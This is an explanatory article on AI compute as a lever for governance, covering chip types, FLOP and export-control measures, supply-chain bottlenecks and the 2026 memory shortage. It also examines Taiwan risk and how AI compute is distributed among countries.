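# AI chips, computing power and talent as limits on who can build and govern AI

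## What is AI compute, and why would anyone govern AI through it?

In AI, "compute" means computing power, both the chips that train and run models and the arithmetic those chips perform. The most capable models need very large amounts of it. A handful of firms design and make the chips, AI companies want more than they can buy, and the United States restricts which foreign customers may have the most powerful ones. Skilled researchers and engineers are also scarce, and governments limit their movement too. Building advanced AI therefore depends partly on getting hardware and people, and some governments have begun to treat the hardware as a way to control AI.

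An AI chip is a processor built to do the arithmetic that neural networks require. A modern AI model is a neural network, in practice a very long list of numbers (its weights) that a computer multiplies and adds together with the numbers representing an input. Most of these multiplications don't depend on one another, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units can do far more of them at once than an ordinary processor can. The leading families are Nvidia's GPUs (which descend from graphics chips), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022 at about $34,000, has become the standard for comparing AI chips. A frontier project, which aims to build the most capable models of its time, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of such chips.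 At the leading AI companies for which Epoch AI has figures, chips and the computing time to run them account for 54% to 62% of all spending.

Developers use the chips to train models and to run them. In training, the computer works through enormous quantities of text or other data and adjusts the model's weights until its outputs improve. Running the finished model, as happens each time somebody puts a question to a chatbot, is called inference. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the computing needed for a training run, but popular services produce so many answers that inference takes most of the total. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) collected estimates of inference's share from Google (60% of the energy its machine learning used), Nvidia (80% to 90%) and Amazon's cloud division (90% of its workload). Those figures predate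 ChatGPT, so they are evidence that the pattern is old but a poor guide to today's split.

The remaining use of compute is research experiments, in which a developer tries a new design or training method, often in a small run, before committing to a full training run. Sastry and colleagues mention these experiments only in passing, but they matter a good deal because a company with spare chips can test more ideas, and the ideas that work make every later run cheaper. A rule based only on the size of single training runs covers neither these experiments nor inference.

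### How to count compute

The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one multiplication or addition on decimal numbers. Engineers measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s) and the size of a training run in total FLOP, so the two are related in the same way as speed and distance.

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × seconds

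A chip's peak speed is its maker's rating. Large runs fall well short of it because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Engineers call the share of peak speed that a run achieves its utilisation.

An H100 has a rated peak of about 990 trillion, or roughly 10^15, floating-point operations (FLOP) per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of 10,000 H100s performs 10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second. It would reach 10^26 FLOP in 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 289 days. At 30% utilisation, which Sastry and colleagues assume in their own estimates, it would take 386 days. Ten times as many chips at 40% utilisation would take about 29 days. Sastry and colleagues also put the price of renting an H100 at about $5.60 an hour. At that rate, the 289-day run would use some 69 million chip-hours and cost around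 $390 million.

The total of 10^26 comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required American developers to notify the government of training runs above that size until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act places additional requirements on models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a threshold the same 10,000 chips would pass in 29 days. In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) counted three or four models above the European threshold.

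AI chips differ so much in speed that the number of chips is a poor measure of computing power. Epoch AI therefore converts them into H100-equivalents (H100e), dividing a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an H100. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) counts about one and a half of Amazon's Trainium2 chips as one H100e. Google's newer TPUs each count as more than one H100e. Broadcom, which has them made for Google, shipped roughly 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts these at 2 million H100e.

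The H100e conversion leaves out how fast data moves from memory to the processor and between chips, and inference depends heavily on both. Epoch AI built an index that includes them, and by that measure the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that work through long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. A country's H100e total is therefore only a rough guide to how many AI agents it could run.

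American export rules use another measure, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's rated speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. For the H100 that is 990 × 16, or about 15,800. Halving the bit length roughly doubles the speed, so 8-bit arithmetic gives about the same TPP, and the score doesn't depend on which precision the maker advertises. Since January 2026, US officials have reviewed applications to export chips to China or Macau case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000, its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and the sale meets other conditions, according to the law firm Covington's summary of the rule, *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

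### Why chips are easier to govern than the other inputs

In 2018, Tim Hwang drew attention to hardware as a means of influencing AI. The framework that now organises the subject came in February 2024 from Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers at OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, several universities and other bodies. Later sections test whether its premises still hold.

Their case depends on compute being both important and controllable. As evidence of its importance, they note that the compute behind notable AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years, doubling about every six months. Better chips explain only a little of this, since the computation a dollar buys doubled every two to two and a half years. Developers got most of the growth by paying for ever larger clusters, and they kept doing so because more compute kept producing better models. Researchers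 have found scaling laws, which describe how a model's error on its training task (for a language model, predicting the next word) falls smoothly as compute, data and the number of weights rise. Skill at a particular job can still appear suddenly, and nobody can predict it from these laws with much confidence.

For controllability the argument rests on four properties of compute.

AI compute is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and the building that houses it needs permits, power lines and cooling equipment. Datasets and algorithms are harder to detect because they fit on a drive. Skilled people are easier to notice than data or algorithms, since they have employers and often publish, but satellites can't find them. Sastry and colleagues admit that an owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and that even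 when a data centre is in plain view, outsiders can't see which models run there.

Compute is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. A chip also has finite throughput, so the capacity one user takes up is unavailable to others. Data and algorithms lack both features once they are public, because anyone can copy them for almost nothing and taking down the original does little to stop them. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. A state can refuse someone a visa, but civil liberties rightly limit how far it can control what people work on.

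Compute can also be quantified. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed, memory and link bandwidth. The size of a dataset is a weak guide to its value. Talent is the hardest input to measure because citation counts vary by field and favour older researchers, and there is no standard unit for comparing engineers as there is for chips, which can be counted in H100-equivalents.

Finally, the supply chain for compute is concentrated. One company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, and it depends on machines that only one other company, ASML, makes. A rule that binds a few firms can therefore reach most of the world's supply. Data, by contrast, comes from many sources, and algorithms and trained researchers come from many universities and companies.

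Sastry and colleagues score the inputs and the trained model on each property. Only compute scores high on excludability. The other scores follow.

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Skilled people | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

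These ratings are judgements, and at least one looks too high. Data gets a "medium" for excludability, which is fair only while its owners keep it secret.

Governments can regulate a model more easily during training than afterward. Training takes a large, visible cluster of chips, but the finished model can run on modest hardware. Once a developer publishes the weights or a thief steals them, no regulator will find every copy. Sastry and colleagues conclude that rules on how people use AI cannot prevent the gravest harms by themselves, and that governments also need rules on development, with compute as the most practical input to track.

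In 2023, Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison came close to the opposite view. They wrote that inspectors can count nuclear weapons, whereas AI advances in people's minds and in laboratories, which leaves arms control little to work with. But AI also needs physical machines, and the four properties make those machines a possible target for regulation. This reply holds as long as dangerous capabilities require a great many machines, but efficiency gains reduce the number needed.

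### What governments could do with compute

Sastry and colleagues sort the possible policies under visibility, allocation and enforcement.

Visibility means knowing who builds and runs large models. A government could require cloud companies to verify the identity of customers who rent very large amounts of compute and to report those jobs, much as American businesses must report cash payments above $10,000. Cloud companies already track how much compute each customer uses, because they bill by the chip-hour. They may also be able to tell training from inference without reading a customer's data, since clusters that serve users constantly exchange data over the internet, while training clusters mostly read data stored on site.

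Allocation means changing who gets compute. Heim and colleagues give the example of the National AI Research Resource, an American pilot programme that offers researchers computing time for work on topics such as clean energy, public health or defences against the misuse of AI. Allocation can also mean denying compute, mainly through export controls. Sastry and colleagues class these controls as "negative redistribution", the counterpart of programmes that would give poorer countries more compute.

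Enforcement means preventing or punishing rule violations. One idea is to build chips that limit fast connections to any chip outside a small authorised group. A university could still use a small number of these chips at full speed, but a buyer of ten thousand could not join them into the kind of cluster that a frontier training run needs. No such chip existed when Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024. Sastry and colleagues call hardware-based enforcement "highly speculative", and it is further from use than any other policy they discuss.

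### The risks its proponents name

Sastry and colleagues put privacy first among the dangers of compute governance because almost everything people do now involves a computer, so a power to monitor computation can become a power to monitor people. Companies' secrets are also at risk. A regulator that knew who was training which models, where and with how many chips would hold information that rival firms and foreign intelligence services wanted. A leak could speed up the AI race that the rules were meant to slow.

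Concentration of power is at least as great a concern. Officials who decide who gets compute have power over the economy and politics, and companies will try to capture those officials. Some of the proposed tools would reduce one risk but create another. For example, requiring several parties to approve a large training run before the chips will start would prevent any single actor from launching a reckless one, but it would also give each party a veto over technical progress. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, notes that several of its nineteen co-authors worked at OpenAI and calls suspicion of bias towards AI developers "healthy". There are grounds for that suspicion, since critics of compute licensing had already objected that it could shut out new competitors. The co-authors also disagreed about which of the policies, if any, would be desirable.

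Compute controls may also fail to work. Buyers cut off by a government may smuggle chips, rent them abroad or build their own supply chain. Some dangerous models may need little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10^23 FLOP to train, about a two-hundredth of the estimated compute for GPT-4, and a limit low enough to catch a harmful model of that size would also catch many harmless ones. Changing a finished model can take even less compute. Researchers removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 with $200 and one GPU. Sastry and colleagues therefore recommend compute controls mainly for dangers that come from a small number of very large models.

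As safeguards, they therefore propose that controls apply only to industrial-scale AI computing, and only where the possible harm is too great for anyone to make good afterwards, and that regulators review the thresholds at least once a year. This scope would leave out most computing. They estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. They concede that the separation between data-centre and consumer chips may not last. A determined group could in principle train a large model on thousands of linked gaming GPUs, with some loss of performance, and governments would then have to rely more on other tools.

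## Why are advanced AI chips scarce?

The concentrated supply chain that makes compute easier to govern also slows its growth. An AI chip passes through several firms in sequence, most of which have few or no rivals. As Epoch AI points out, output can grow only as fast as the slowest step. If TSMC doubles its capacity but the memory makers don't, TSMC's new factories will produce few extra AI chips.

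### From design to data centre

Nvidia, an American company, designs the Blackwell GPU and its successor, Rubin, which has only recently begun to ship. Other companies manufacture the chips. At the end of 2025, Nvidia's chips supplied over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use worldwide, and Google's supplied the next largest share. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, with the computing power of 23 million H100s. Designing a new chip takes years, but once the design exists, Nvidia can order as many copies as the factories will make, so the shortage arises after the design stage.

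Nvidia sends its chip designs to TSMC, most of whose factories are in Taiwan. ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank, put Taiwan's share of world capacity for making the most complex logic chips at 92%, and the American share in 2022 at zero. TSMC is now investing in several factories in Arizona and others in Japan and Germany.

A fabrication plant, or fab, builds up circuits on a wafer, which is a silicon disc. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which project the circuit onto the wafer with light of very short wavelength. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that sells these machines. A new fab may cost tens of billions of dollars and take several years to build, according to Fortune (2026). In an interview that LongPort summarised, the chip-industry analyst Dylan Patel named clean rooms, the dust-free halls that house the machines, as the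 biggest bottleneck in fabrication for 2026 and 2027. He thinks the machines themselves may become the constraint later.

AI chips also use up wafers quickly. The piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, called the logic die, can't be larger than about 850 square millimetres, and Blackwell has two dies of about that size. Only around 60 of them fit on a wafer. Some will contain a defect, and the share that escape falls exponentially with size:

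share of flawless dies ≈ e^(−defects per cm² × die area in cm²)

Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect. At a hypothetical rate of one defect per 10 cm², 90% of dies the size of a phone processor (about 1 cm²) would be flawless, but only 43% of 8.5 cm² dies would be. Chip designers salvage many flawed dies by switching off the faulty part. Even so, a wafer that could supply processors for hundreds of phones yields at most 30 Blackwell chips.

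The logic dies need memory that can feed them fast enough. Blackwell carries eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and each stack is a pile of DRAM dies, DRAM being the working memory found in every computer. HBM is the most expensive component of an AI chip. Three firms make most of it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. If all of Nvidia's 5.9 million chips carried eight stacks, Nvidia would need about 47 million stacks this year. (Huawei, which has little access to those suppliers, will produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia, chiefly for lack of HBM.)

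SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron ship the memory stacks to TSMC for advanced packaging. TSMC sets them beside the logic dies on an interposer, a base layer, usually of silicon, with thousands of very fine copper connections. An ordinary circuit board has no room for so many. TSMC calls this process CoWoS, and plans to increase the package size from 5.5 times the largest printable die in 2026 to 9.5 times in 2027 and 14 times in 2028. By area alone, a 300-millimetre wafer has room for fifteen packages of the 2026 size but fewer than six of the 2028 size. TSMC therefore has to add a lot of packaging capacity just to ship the same number of its largest chips, although each one will do far more computation.

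Contract manufacturers, mainly Taiwanese firms such as Foxconn and Quanta, then build the finished chips into servers. One of Nvidia's server racks joins 72 GPUs. Server assembly is easier to expand than chipmaking, but the racks are becoming hard to power. The International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, says in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that by 2027 a rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much electricity at its peak as 65 households. Such racks need transformers and power electronics, some of which depend on materials from a few producers, notably in China.

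The data centre and its power supply are the last links in the chain. Patel considers data centres much quicker to build than fabs, but connecting one to the grid can take longer than building it. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines as bottlenecks alongside memory and advanced packaging, on a timeline that runs to six years. Some American developers plan to burn gas on site instead of waiting, but satellite images indicate that only about a fifth of these projects have started clearing land or building. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, so there is a queue for those too. The IEA also estimates that on-site generating capacity has to exceed demand by 30% to 70% to be reliable, so a one-gigawatt data centre would need 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts of it.

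The IEA's *World Energy Outlook* (November 2026) projects that data centres will double their electricity use to about 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reported that the agency sees slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment, chip packaging and memory as holding back growth. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can now support. Fewer than 100 projects would together draw as much power as Britain at peak demand, according to *IEA拉响能源“需求警报* (2026), a report on the outlook by the Chinese financial portal 金融界. These plans overstate what developers will build. The IEA expects some projects never to happen, and developers often request larger connections than they need at first.

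### The shortage of 2026

Memory was probably the biggest bottleneck among these steps in 2026. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI judged high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to be perhaps the main constraint on AI chip production, and a Micron executive called the gap between demand and supply the worst in 25 years in the industry. The IEA expects the HBM shortage to last through at least the end of 2027.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) strains memory supply well beyond AI because it takes so much silicon. Micron told investors in March 2024 that its HBM of that generation used about three times as much wafer area as DDR5, the current standard memory for PCs and servers, to store the same amount of data. Part of the difference arises because each HBM die gives up space to the vertical connections that run through the stack and to a very wide interface with the processor. Stacking also causes losses. If each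 of twelve layers has a 98% chance of being added without a fault, only about 78% of stacks will work (0.98^12), and a failed stack can waste eleven good dies along with the bad one.

If a memory maker moves a fifth of its wafers from DDR5 to HBM, its DDR5 output falls by 20%. The HBM it gains equals only about 7% of the factory's previous output in bits, so total output drops by about 13% even though every machine is as busy as before. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron have all shifted capacity toward HBM, and AI servers also need large amounts of ordinary memory. In October 2025 buyers with contracts paid $8.70 for a DDR5 chip that holds 16 gigabits, and by September 2026 they were paying $48 (Herbst, 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*).

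Industry sources quoted in *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* (Han, 2026) said that by August 2026 memory makers had finished much of their negotiation over who would get their 2027 output. Buyers had good reason to settle early. Willy Shih of Harvard Business School expects new memory factories to reach volume production only in late 2027 or 2028, so almost all memory sold in 2027 has to come from existing ones. Buyers with contracts may still receive less than they ordered. Team Group, a Taiwanese maker of memory products, had contracts in 2026 but couldn't get enough chips.

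Many of these claims come from companies that benefit when customers fear a shortage. Team Group's chief executive predicted that supply and demand would not balance before the second half of 2028, on an earnings call where the company also reported record revenue and a gross margin of 49.3%. SK Hynix says the shortage will last until 2030. But a fivefold price rise is hard to explain by sellers' exaggeration, and the companies paying it complain just as much.

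*TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) reported in July 2026 that TSMC was also short of capacity, both in its most advanced fabrication processes and in CoWoS packaging. Nvidia and other AI chip designers couldn't get all they wanted, and demand spilled over to other foundries, to packaging and testing firms, and to fabs outside Taiwan. Makers of other products want the same capacity. Deloitte calls the competition for wafers and packaging "zero-sum", which is roughly true over periods too short to build new factories.

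AI chips were scarce even though output was growing very fast. The total computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. That is slower than in 2023, when it grew about sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before the release of Nvidia's Rubin chips. The computing power of the Google TPUs shipped by Broadcom doubled in a single quarter of 2026.

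Most of the growth in the computing power Nvidia sells comes from better chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 4.5 million chips in 2025, so the 5.9 million expected in 2026 would be an increase of only 31%. The average 2026 chip provides nearly as much computing power as four H100s. Part of that gain comes from better circuits and lower-precision arithmetic. The rest comes from putting more silicon and memory into each package, and the industry is short of both.

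Demand has grown faster still. According to the IEA, the major model providers reported three times as many active users and five times as much revenue as a year earlier. Revenue is a rough measure of the need for chips, because prices change and models become cheaper to run. The energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, but users have responded by giving AI bigger tasks. An agentic job or a generated video can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query. Chipmakers could in principle have built for this demand several years ago. But according to Fortune, they add capacity cautiously because a fab takes years to finish and they bear the cost if demand has collapsed by then.

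### How suppliers ration chips

Suppliers sell much of what they make under contract, at prices below what other buyers would pay, and choose which customers get contracts. If they auctioned everything instead, the price would rise until nobody was left waiting. Team Group's chief executive put the gap between contract and spot prices for memory at 30% to 50%. Companies without contracts therefore wait behind those that have them, and pay more if they can find chips at all.

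Customers get contracts by committing early and for long periods. SK Hynix has signed long-term agreements for more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028. According to *The AI Supply Crunch Is Here*, Nvidia reportedly bought most of the memory it needs for 2026, and part of what it needs for 2027, well in advance, and has invested in other technology firms to secure its supply chain. Such prepayments and investments help suppliers finance new factories and make building them less risky, so it is rational for suppliers to serve these customers first.

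Hyperscalers can make these commitments. The same article forecasts that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle will spend a combined $750 billion or more on capital investment in 2026. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts their share of the world's compute at 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Their share grew partly because of scarcity and partly because they wanted chips more than anyone else did, but a system that rewards size and early payment will tend to reinforce that growth.

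Universities are in a much weaker position than the hyperscalers to secure chips. At the 2022 price, a thousand H100s cost $34 million, which is a major purchase for most universities but only about 1/22,000 of what the five hyperscalers will spend this year. No supplier needs to reserve capacity for such an order. Research grants run for a few years and rarely allow a university to pay now for chips that arrive in 2028. Smaller states have more money but face similar constraints. Their parliaments vote on budgets annually, and procurement rules require a public tender, which works poorly for chips whose price can rise fivefold in a year.

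The effects of the shortage are best documented for companies, and its effect on public buyers is an inference from how the market works. According to Herbst, Apple raised the starting prices of the iPhone 18 Pro line by $100 and then reportedly ordered fewer parts, and the research firm IDC expects smartphone shipments to fall 16.7% in 2026. If Apple has trouble, a national research ministry is unlikely to do better unless it can offer a supplier something besides the purchase price, such as land, cheap electricity or a factory subsidy.

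### What a Taiwan crisis would do

The AI chip supply chain runs through Taiwan for fabrication, packaging and server assembly, and China claims the island as its territory. Bloomberg Economics (2026), which did not consider war imminent, estimated that a US-China war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6% of global GDP, and severely restrict access to logic chips. ITIF reported an earlier estimate by economists at the US International Trade Commission that a major disruption to America's chip trade with Taiwan would raise American logic-chip prices by 59%.

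A semiconductor supply shock might hurt China more than the United States. In October 2026 Daniel Carey of Epoch AI estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to such shocks. Carey used input-output tables, which record how much each industry in each country buys from every other, to trace chips and to model both a Taiwan shock and a decoupling of the two economies.

Such tables capture dependence that trade statistics miss. Suppose a carmaker spends $2 on chips for every $100 of cars it sells. It also spends $30 on electronic modules, and chips account for a fifth of the modules' value, or another $6. The carmaker's exposure is then $8, four times what its own chip purchases suggest. Economists extend the sum through every layer of suppliers with a matrix A, whose entries give the value of each input needed per dollar of each output:

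total requirements = I + A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)^(−1)

Here I is the final product, A its direct inputs, A² the inputs to those inputs, and so on. This method can trace chips only if they have their own row in the table. *Vulnerabilities in the semiconductor supply chain*, an OECD working paper, uses new data that separate semiconductors from the wider computer and electronics industry. Without that separation, a country that assembles laptops and one that makes processors would be hard to tell apart.

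Input-output tables, in their simplest form, assume that each product's inputs are fixed, which overstates losses because firms can find substitutes, draw down stocks or redesign products. The tables also measure dependence by value, which understates losses when a missing $1 chip holds up a $40,000 car. Both errors affect both countries, so a ratio between them is probably more reliable than any estimate of losses in dollars.

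The 2.7 figure concerns whole economies, and China's has many factories that build chips into other goods. In frontier AI, however, American companies get nearly all their chips from TSMC, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* argues that America's ability to lead in AI depends on Taiwan's suppliers. Huawei increasingly relies on SMIC, a foundry in mainland China. A blockade of Taiwan could therefore hurt China's economy more than America's, but hurt America's AI industry more than China's. A government that looked only at the 2.7 figure would misjudge how much leverage each side has.

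Moving fabs to Arizona reduces American exposure but doesn't end it. More than 5% of the equipment and materials supplied to US chipmakers come from China, which also has some 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). Crises elsewhere can also affect fabs in Asia. When the war in Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, electricity costs rose across much of Asia and Europe, though not in the United States, which produces more gas than it uses. Epoch AI identified chip fabs and data centres as the two steps in the compute supply chain that depend on electricity in those regions. It concluded in April that a long closure probably wouldn't derail the expansion of compute but could slow data centre construction.

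### Could the shortage end in a glut?

Shih has warned that memory booms have always ended once new factories opened. When prices are high, every manufacturer builds at about the same time, so the new factories start production together. Most of a fab's costs are fixed, so its owner keeps it running even when prices are low, which prolongs the glut. In *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, Howell (2026) raises the same risk of overcapacity for the current boom.

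This time the demand comes from a small group of buyers whose spending is outgrowing their income. According to a June 2026 calculation in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the five hyperscalers' capital spending was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. The IEA likewise says that data-centre investment has become too large for companies to fund from their own balance sheets, so it depends on capital markets and on investors' expectations of a return. If lenders lost confidence in 2028, orders could fall just as the new fabs reached full production.

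Long-term agreements give suppliers some protection if demand falls, but customers may be unable to pay, and a supplier may prefer renegotiating with a hyperscaler to suing it. The IEA, however, thinks data-centre demand could exceed its projections after 2030, once today's investments relieve the bottlenecks. The forecast of shortage through 2027 is fairly safe because any factories that could end it sooner would already have to be nearly finished. Forecasts for 2029 or 2030 depend mostly on how much people will pay for AI by then, which SK Hynix can predict little better than anyone else.

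A glut would help universities and smaller states, which could buy at low prices without prepaying. The glut might not last long, because memory makers cut investment when they lose money. When demand recovered, they would again need years to add capacity.

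## Which countries have AI compute, and which do not?

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The other 190 or so countries share the remaining 18%. These figures are based on where the chips are located, and rankings based on who owns or uses them give different results.

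### Location, ownership, use and technology

The Malaysian company YTL and the Chinese company GDS jointly developed a large data centre in Malaysia. According to Pacific Forum, a foreign-policy institute, it runs servers built around Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and its customers include Sea Ltd., a Singapore internet company with some Chinese shareholders. The compute is located in Malaysia, owned by Malaysian and Chinese companies, and used partly by a Singaporean one. The technology is American, though TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan.

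Each of these connections gives a government some power over the site. Malaysia can inspect the building or cut off its electricity, China can pressure GDS, Singapore regulates Sea, and the United States can refuse to let Nvidia ship more servers. If an American cloud company ran the data centre, US law enforcement could also demand data held there under the Cloud Act of 2018. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, points out that the act covers American companies wherever their servers are.

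The Oxford study *人工智能计算主权*, by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, examines what governments call compute sovereignty at three of these levels: the data centre's territory, its owner's nationality and the chip vendor's nationality. Who uses the chips is worth adding as a fourth level, because the companies that build the best-known models rent most of their chips.

Having companies in the AI supply chain, or hosting part of it, does not by itself establish government control, according to *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026). The report compares 47 countries and territories by what their companies do and by what happens on their soil. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the supply chain, but only one of the recorded activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam has four on its territory and one through its own companies.

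### Where the chips are

Epoch AI uses customs records to estimate where AI chips are. Companies package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so most chips cross a border before anyone uses them. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, reported two more results from the same work. The United States took 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, so its lead is growing. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but 10% of the computing power, which implies that the average chip in China is about half as fast as the average elsewhere.

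Customs data have some large gaps. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, considers this mismatch consistent with smuggling. Mismatches also arise because honest traders classify the same goods differently. The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* tracks three customs codes that cover AI servers and parts, but also much other equipment. In July 2025, the totals for the three codes nearly matched, with the United States recording $12.9 billion of imports from Taiwan and Taiwan recording $13.3 billion of exports. But for one of the codes, the American figure was $8.9 billion and the Taiwanese figure $3.9 billion, so an estimate based on that code alone could be off by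 a factor of two.

Company accounts are a worse guide to where chips are located. Malaysia's chip imports in one quarter of 2025 were worth about an eighth of Nvidia's sales, which would normally require Nvidia to report the country separately. Notebookcheck noted that Nvidia instead breaks down its revenue by the customer's billing address, so the accounts don't show where the hardware went.

Researchers can also locate AI compute by identifying the buildings that house it. In August 2026, Epoch AI had satellite images, power capacity and operator details for 75 large AI sites. These data are good evidence about individual sites but poor evidence of how compute is distributed among countries. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which maps a later version of the data with 86 sites, found only three in China and attributes this to what open sources can verify.

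### Who owns the chips, and who uses them

The five American hyperscalers' 71% share of compute at the end of 2025 and the 72% of compute located in the United States cover different sets of chips. The hyperscalers keep some of their chips abroad, and other companies also own chips in the United States.

Google owns AI chips with the computing power of about 5 million Nvidia H100s, a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Its own TPUs provide nearly 4 million of that. Chinese companies together own just over 5% of the world's total, about half the share located in China. Smuggled chips, which the ownership data leave out, probably explain part of the gap.

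Epoch AI estimates ownership by dividing each vendor's sales among buyers, using company disclosures, analysts' figures and press reports. Where evidence is limited, it runs many simulations with different assumptions and reports the middle result. It puts a sizeable minority of chips in a category called "Other". Vendors count a sale when they deliver chips to the firm that assembles the servers, which can be months before the chips are in use.

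Outside the United States, data centres are often run by foreign companies. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, using public information up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18% of the projects but accounted for 48% of total investment, and for 56% of investment in projects described as serving AI. Domestic operators accounted for 11% of total investment and Chinese operators for 5%. The paper identifies no operator for the remaining 36%. If the unknown operators had the same mix of nationalities as the known ones, the American share would be 75%, but many may be local firms that the press ignores. Investment is also only a proxy for computing power, and the data on China are sparse.

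Who uses compute is harder to measure than who owns it. OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025 and rented nearly all of it, chiefly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That was 8.5% of the roughly 20 million H100e that vendors had sold by then. If chips take three to six months to install, only 12 to 16 million were running, and OpenAI's share of those was between 11% and 14%. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI divisions of Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's compute. The rest went to things like recommendation systems, smaller developers and other people's open-weight models.

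Companies can rent out a great deal of compute, so ownership figures don't always show who uses it. In 2026, xAI agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100 equivalents, to its rival Anthropic. Some Chinese companies also rent compute in other countries. Epoch AI reports use by company rather than by country, and cloud providers don't publish what their foreign customers run, so a country's share of the world's AI use is mostly guesswork.

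Technology is the most lopsided of the four. Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, a graphic based on the Oxford research, attributes more than 95% of AI accelerators to American chip companies and lists only the United States and China as having domestic suppliers. A French cloud company with a data centre in France still depends on American chip designs.

### Training-grade, inference-grade or none

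Two censuses by the Oxford group are the best-known attempt to sort countries by what their compute can do. They count cloud regions, which are clusters of data centres that a cloud company offers to customers under a place name. For the first, in October 2023, Lehdonvirta and colleagues checked the websites of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent to see which Nvidia chips customers could rent in each region. They also interviewed ten experts. They treated the A100 (2020) and H100 as suitable for training and the older V100 (2017) as suitable mainly for inference.

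"Compute North vs. Compute South" found 187 cloud regions in 39 countries and territories, of which 101 regions in 30 countries had AI chips. Seventeen countries had training-grade chips, and the term "Compute North" covers all of these except the United States and China. Thirteen countries had only V100s and made up the "Compute South". All other countries were in the "Compute Desert", which included every lower-income country and some rich ones. Only nine regions offered the H100, eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands.

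| Place | Cloud regions, October 2023 | With AI chips | Best grade on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 | 22 | Training |
| China | 36 | 27 | Training |
| European Union | 34 | 11 | Training |
| India | 9 | 3 | Training (one region) |
| United Kingdom | 6 | 2 | Training |
| Saudi Arabia | 2 | 1 | Inference |
| UAE, Qatar and Bahrain | 6 | 0 | None |
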